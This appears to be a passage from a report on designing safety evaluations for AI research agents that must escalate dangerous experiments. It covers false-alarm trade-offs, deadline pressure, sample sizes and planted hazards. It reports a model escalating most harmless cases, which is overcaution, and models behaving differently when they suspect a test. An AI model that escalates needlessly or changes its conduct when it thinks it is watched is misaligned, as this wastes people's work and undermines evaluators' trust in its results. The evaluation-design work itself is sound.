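An agent that escalated every experiment would never miss a danger, but it would be useless. GPT-5.2 came close to this in a medical test. It missed only 3.2% of the 156 cases that needed escalation, but it also escalated 71.3% of the 94 that did not, according to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*. At that rate, a project running 600 harmless protein tests a day would get about 430 false alarms.

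A simple way to penalize false alarms is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of dangers caught. GPT-5.2 would then score 96.8 − 71.3 = 25.5, and an agent that always escalated would score zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised fewer false alarms and would score slightly higher, at 26.9. But it missed more than twice as large a share of the cases that needed escalation, so it should rank below GPT-5.2 if a miss could kill a million people.

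Evaluators should first set a maximum miss rate and reject any agent that exceeds it, then choose the remaining agent with the fewest false alarms. They should count false alarms on the harmless twins separately from those on routine work. An agent that stops for a quarter of the twins may still be worth having, because the twins closely resemble dangerous experiments and are rare in practice. But people will soon ignore an agent that stops for a quarter of routine experiments.

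### Adding a deadline

Each case should come in two versions, one with plenty of time and one in which stopping would mean missing an important deadline. Both versions should have the same number of turns, to avoid the problem with the before-and-after comparison in *PropensityBench*. Escalation also has to work in both. If the agent asks for a decision and gets only error messages, the test measures how it copes with a broken system.

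The people in the simulation should sometimes push back, as Alt's operators did. An agent that stops, hears "I'm supervising this, it's my decision" and then continues has not necessarily done wrong, because the person may have that authority. The records should show who can approve the step, and the agent fails if it accepts approval from someone without the authority to give it.

### Why the test needs 300 dangerous cases

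By the rule of three, an agent has to judge about 300 dangerous cases without a miss before the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the agent's miss rate is below 1%. If the agent misses one case, the laboratory needs about 475 cases to make the same claim, and if it misses two, about 630. The laboratory has to choose the number of cases before it starts, since otherwise it could keep adding cases until the agent passed.

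The versions with a deadline need 300 cases of their own, because an agent may be less reliable under pressure. Testing a new model also requires new cases, because the old ones may be in its training data.

Even a 1% miss rate isn't very low. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, agents that consider ten million proposals will come across about 100 dangerous ones and miss one on average. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, a laboratory would need to test the agent on about 3,000 cases.

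The cases also have to differ from each other. Three hundred descriptions of the same self-copying program would show only that the agent recognises that program. Alt therefore counted the 11 tasks in *SayDo*, not the thousands of episodes, as independent evidence. Even a perfect result on all 11 tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 24% on other tasks of the same kind.

Nobody is likely to think of 300 separate catastrophe mechanisms, so a realistic test might have 30 mechanisms with ten cases each. If the agent's success depends entirely on whether it understands the mechanism, a perfect score would support a miss rate below about 10%, compared with about 1% if all 300 cases were independent. Designers should report both figures.

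### When the agent recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work because it thinks people are watching. It may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, as some of Anthropic's models did in 2026. Either way, the result is a poor guide to what the model would do in a laboratory.

In early versions of *SayDo*, models often suspected they were being tested when they met a hazard straight away. Alt therefore put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one, worded the requests the way a busy colleague would, and used hazard labels only where a real laboratory would have them. In the long projects proposed here, the agent might do several days of routine work before the dangerous step.

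Researchers can also look for signs in the agent's reasoning that it suspects a test, and analyse those cases separately. If an agent passes all 300 cases but suspected a test in 200 of them, only the other 100 are good evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3% rather than 1%. This method works only if the agent writes its suspicions down.

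A laboratory could instead plant dangerous proposals in the agent's real work, with a safeguard to make sure they never run. This is more realistic, but it gives a well-calibrated agent reason to think that any dangerous proposal it sees is probably fake. If one proposal in 1,000 is a planted danger and one in 100,000 is a real one, about 99% of the dangerous proposals are fake.

The agent therefore has to escalate even when it thinks it is being tested. This also makes sense because escalating a fake proposal wastes a little time, while ignoring a real one could be catastrophic. In some test cases, the designers should tell the agent that the danger may be planted and see whether it still stops. An agent that stops only when it is sure the danger is real has failed, even if it does well on the other cases.

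### Hazards nobody thought to plant

Planted hazards test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and the most important dangers may be ones that nobody has. Historical cases do not solve this problem, because today's models have read about mousepox, Castle Bravo and the Morris worm and can pass by remembering what happened. A model trained only on text from before 2001 could be tested fairly on the mousepox case, but it would not be the model the laboratory uses.

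Good test results may not carry over from one setting to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a good record in chat, but that did not last once it controlled a robot arm. This happened with a hazard that the designers chose, so we can't assume that good results will carry over to hazards they never imagined.

Researchers can measure part of this gap by holding back whole families of mechanisms. They might develop the agent's instructions and training using self-copying programs, runaway reactions and escaped organisms, then test the agent on something unlike any of them. The best held-back cases would come from specialists in other fields who had not seen the rest of the test. Researchers could also invent a small world with its own chemistry or biology, in which the agent can recognise the danger only by combining two facts from different documents.

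Suppose an agent catches 99% of the dangers in familiar families and 80% of those in held-back families. The laboratory should plan for the agent to miss at least 20% of unforeseen dangers, and probably more, because people had foreseen even the held-back ones.
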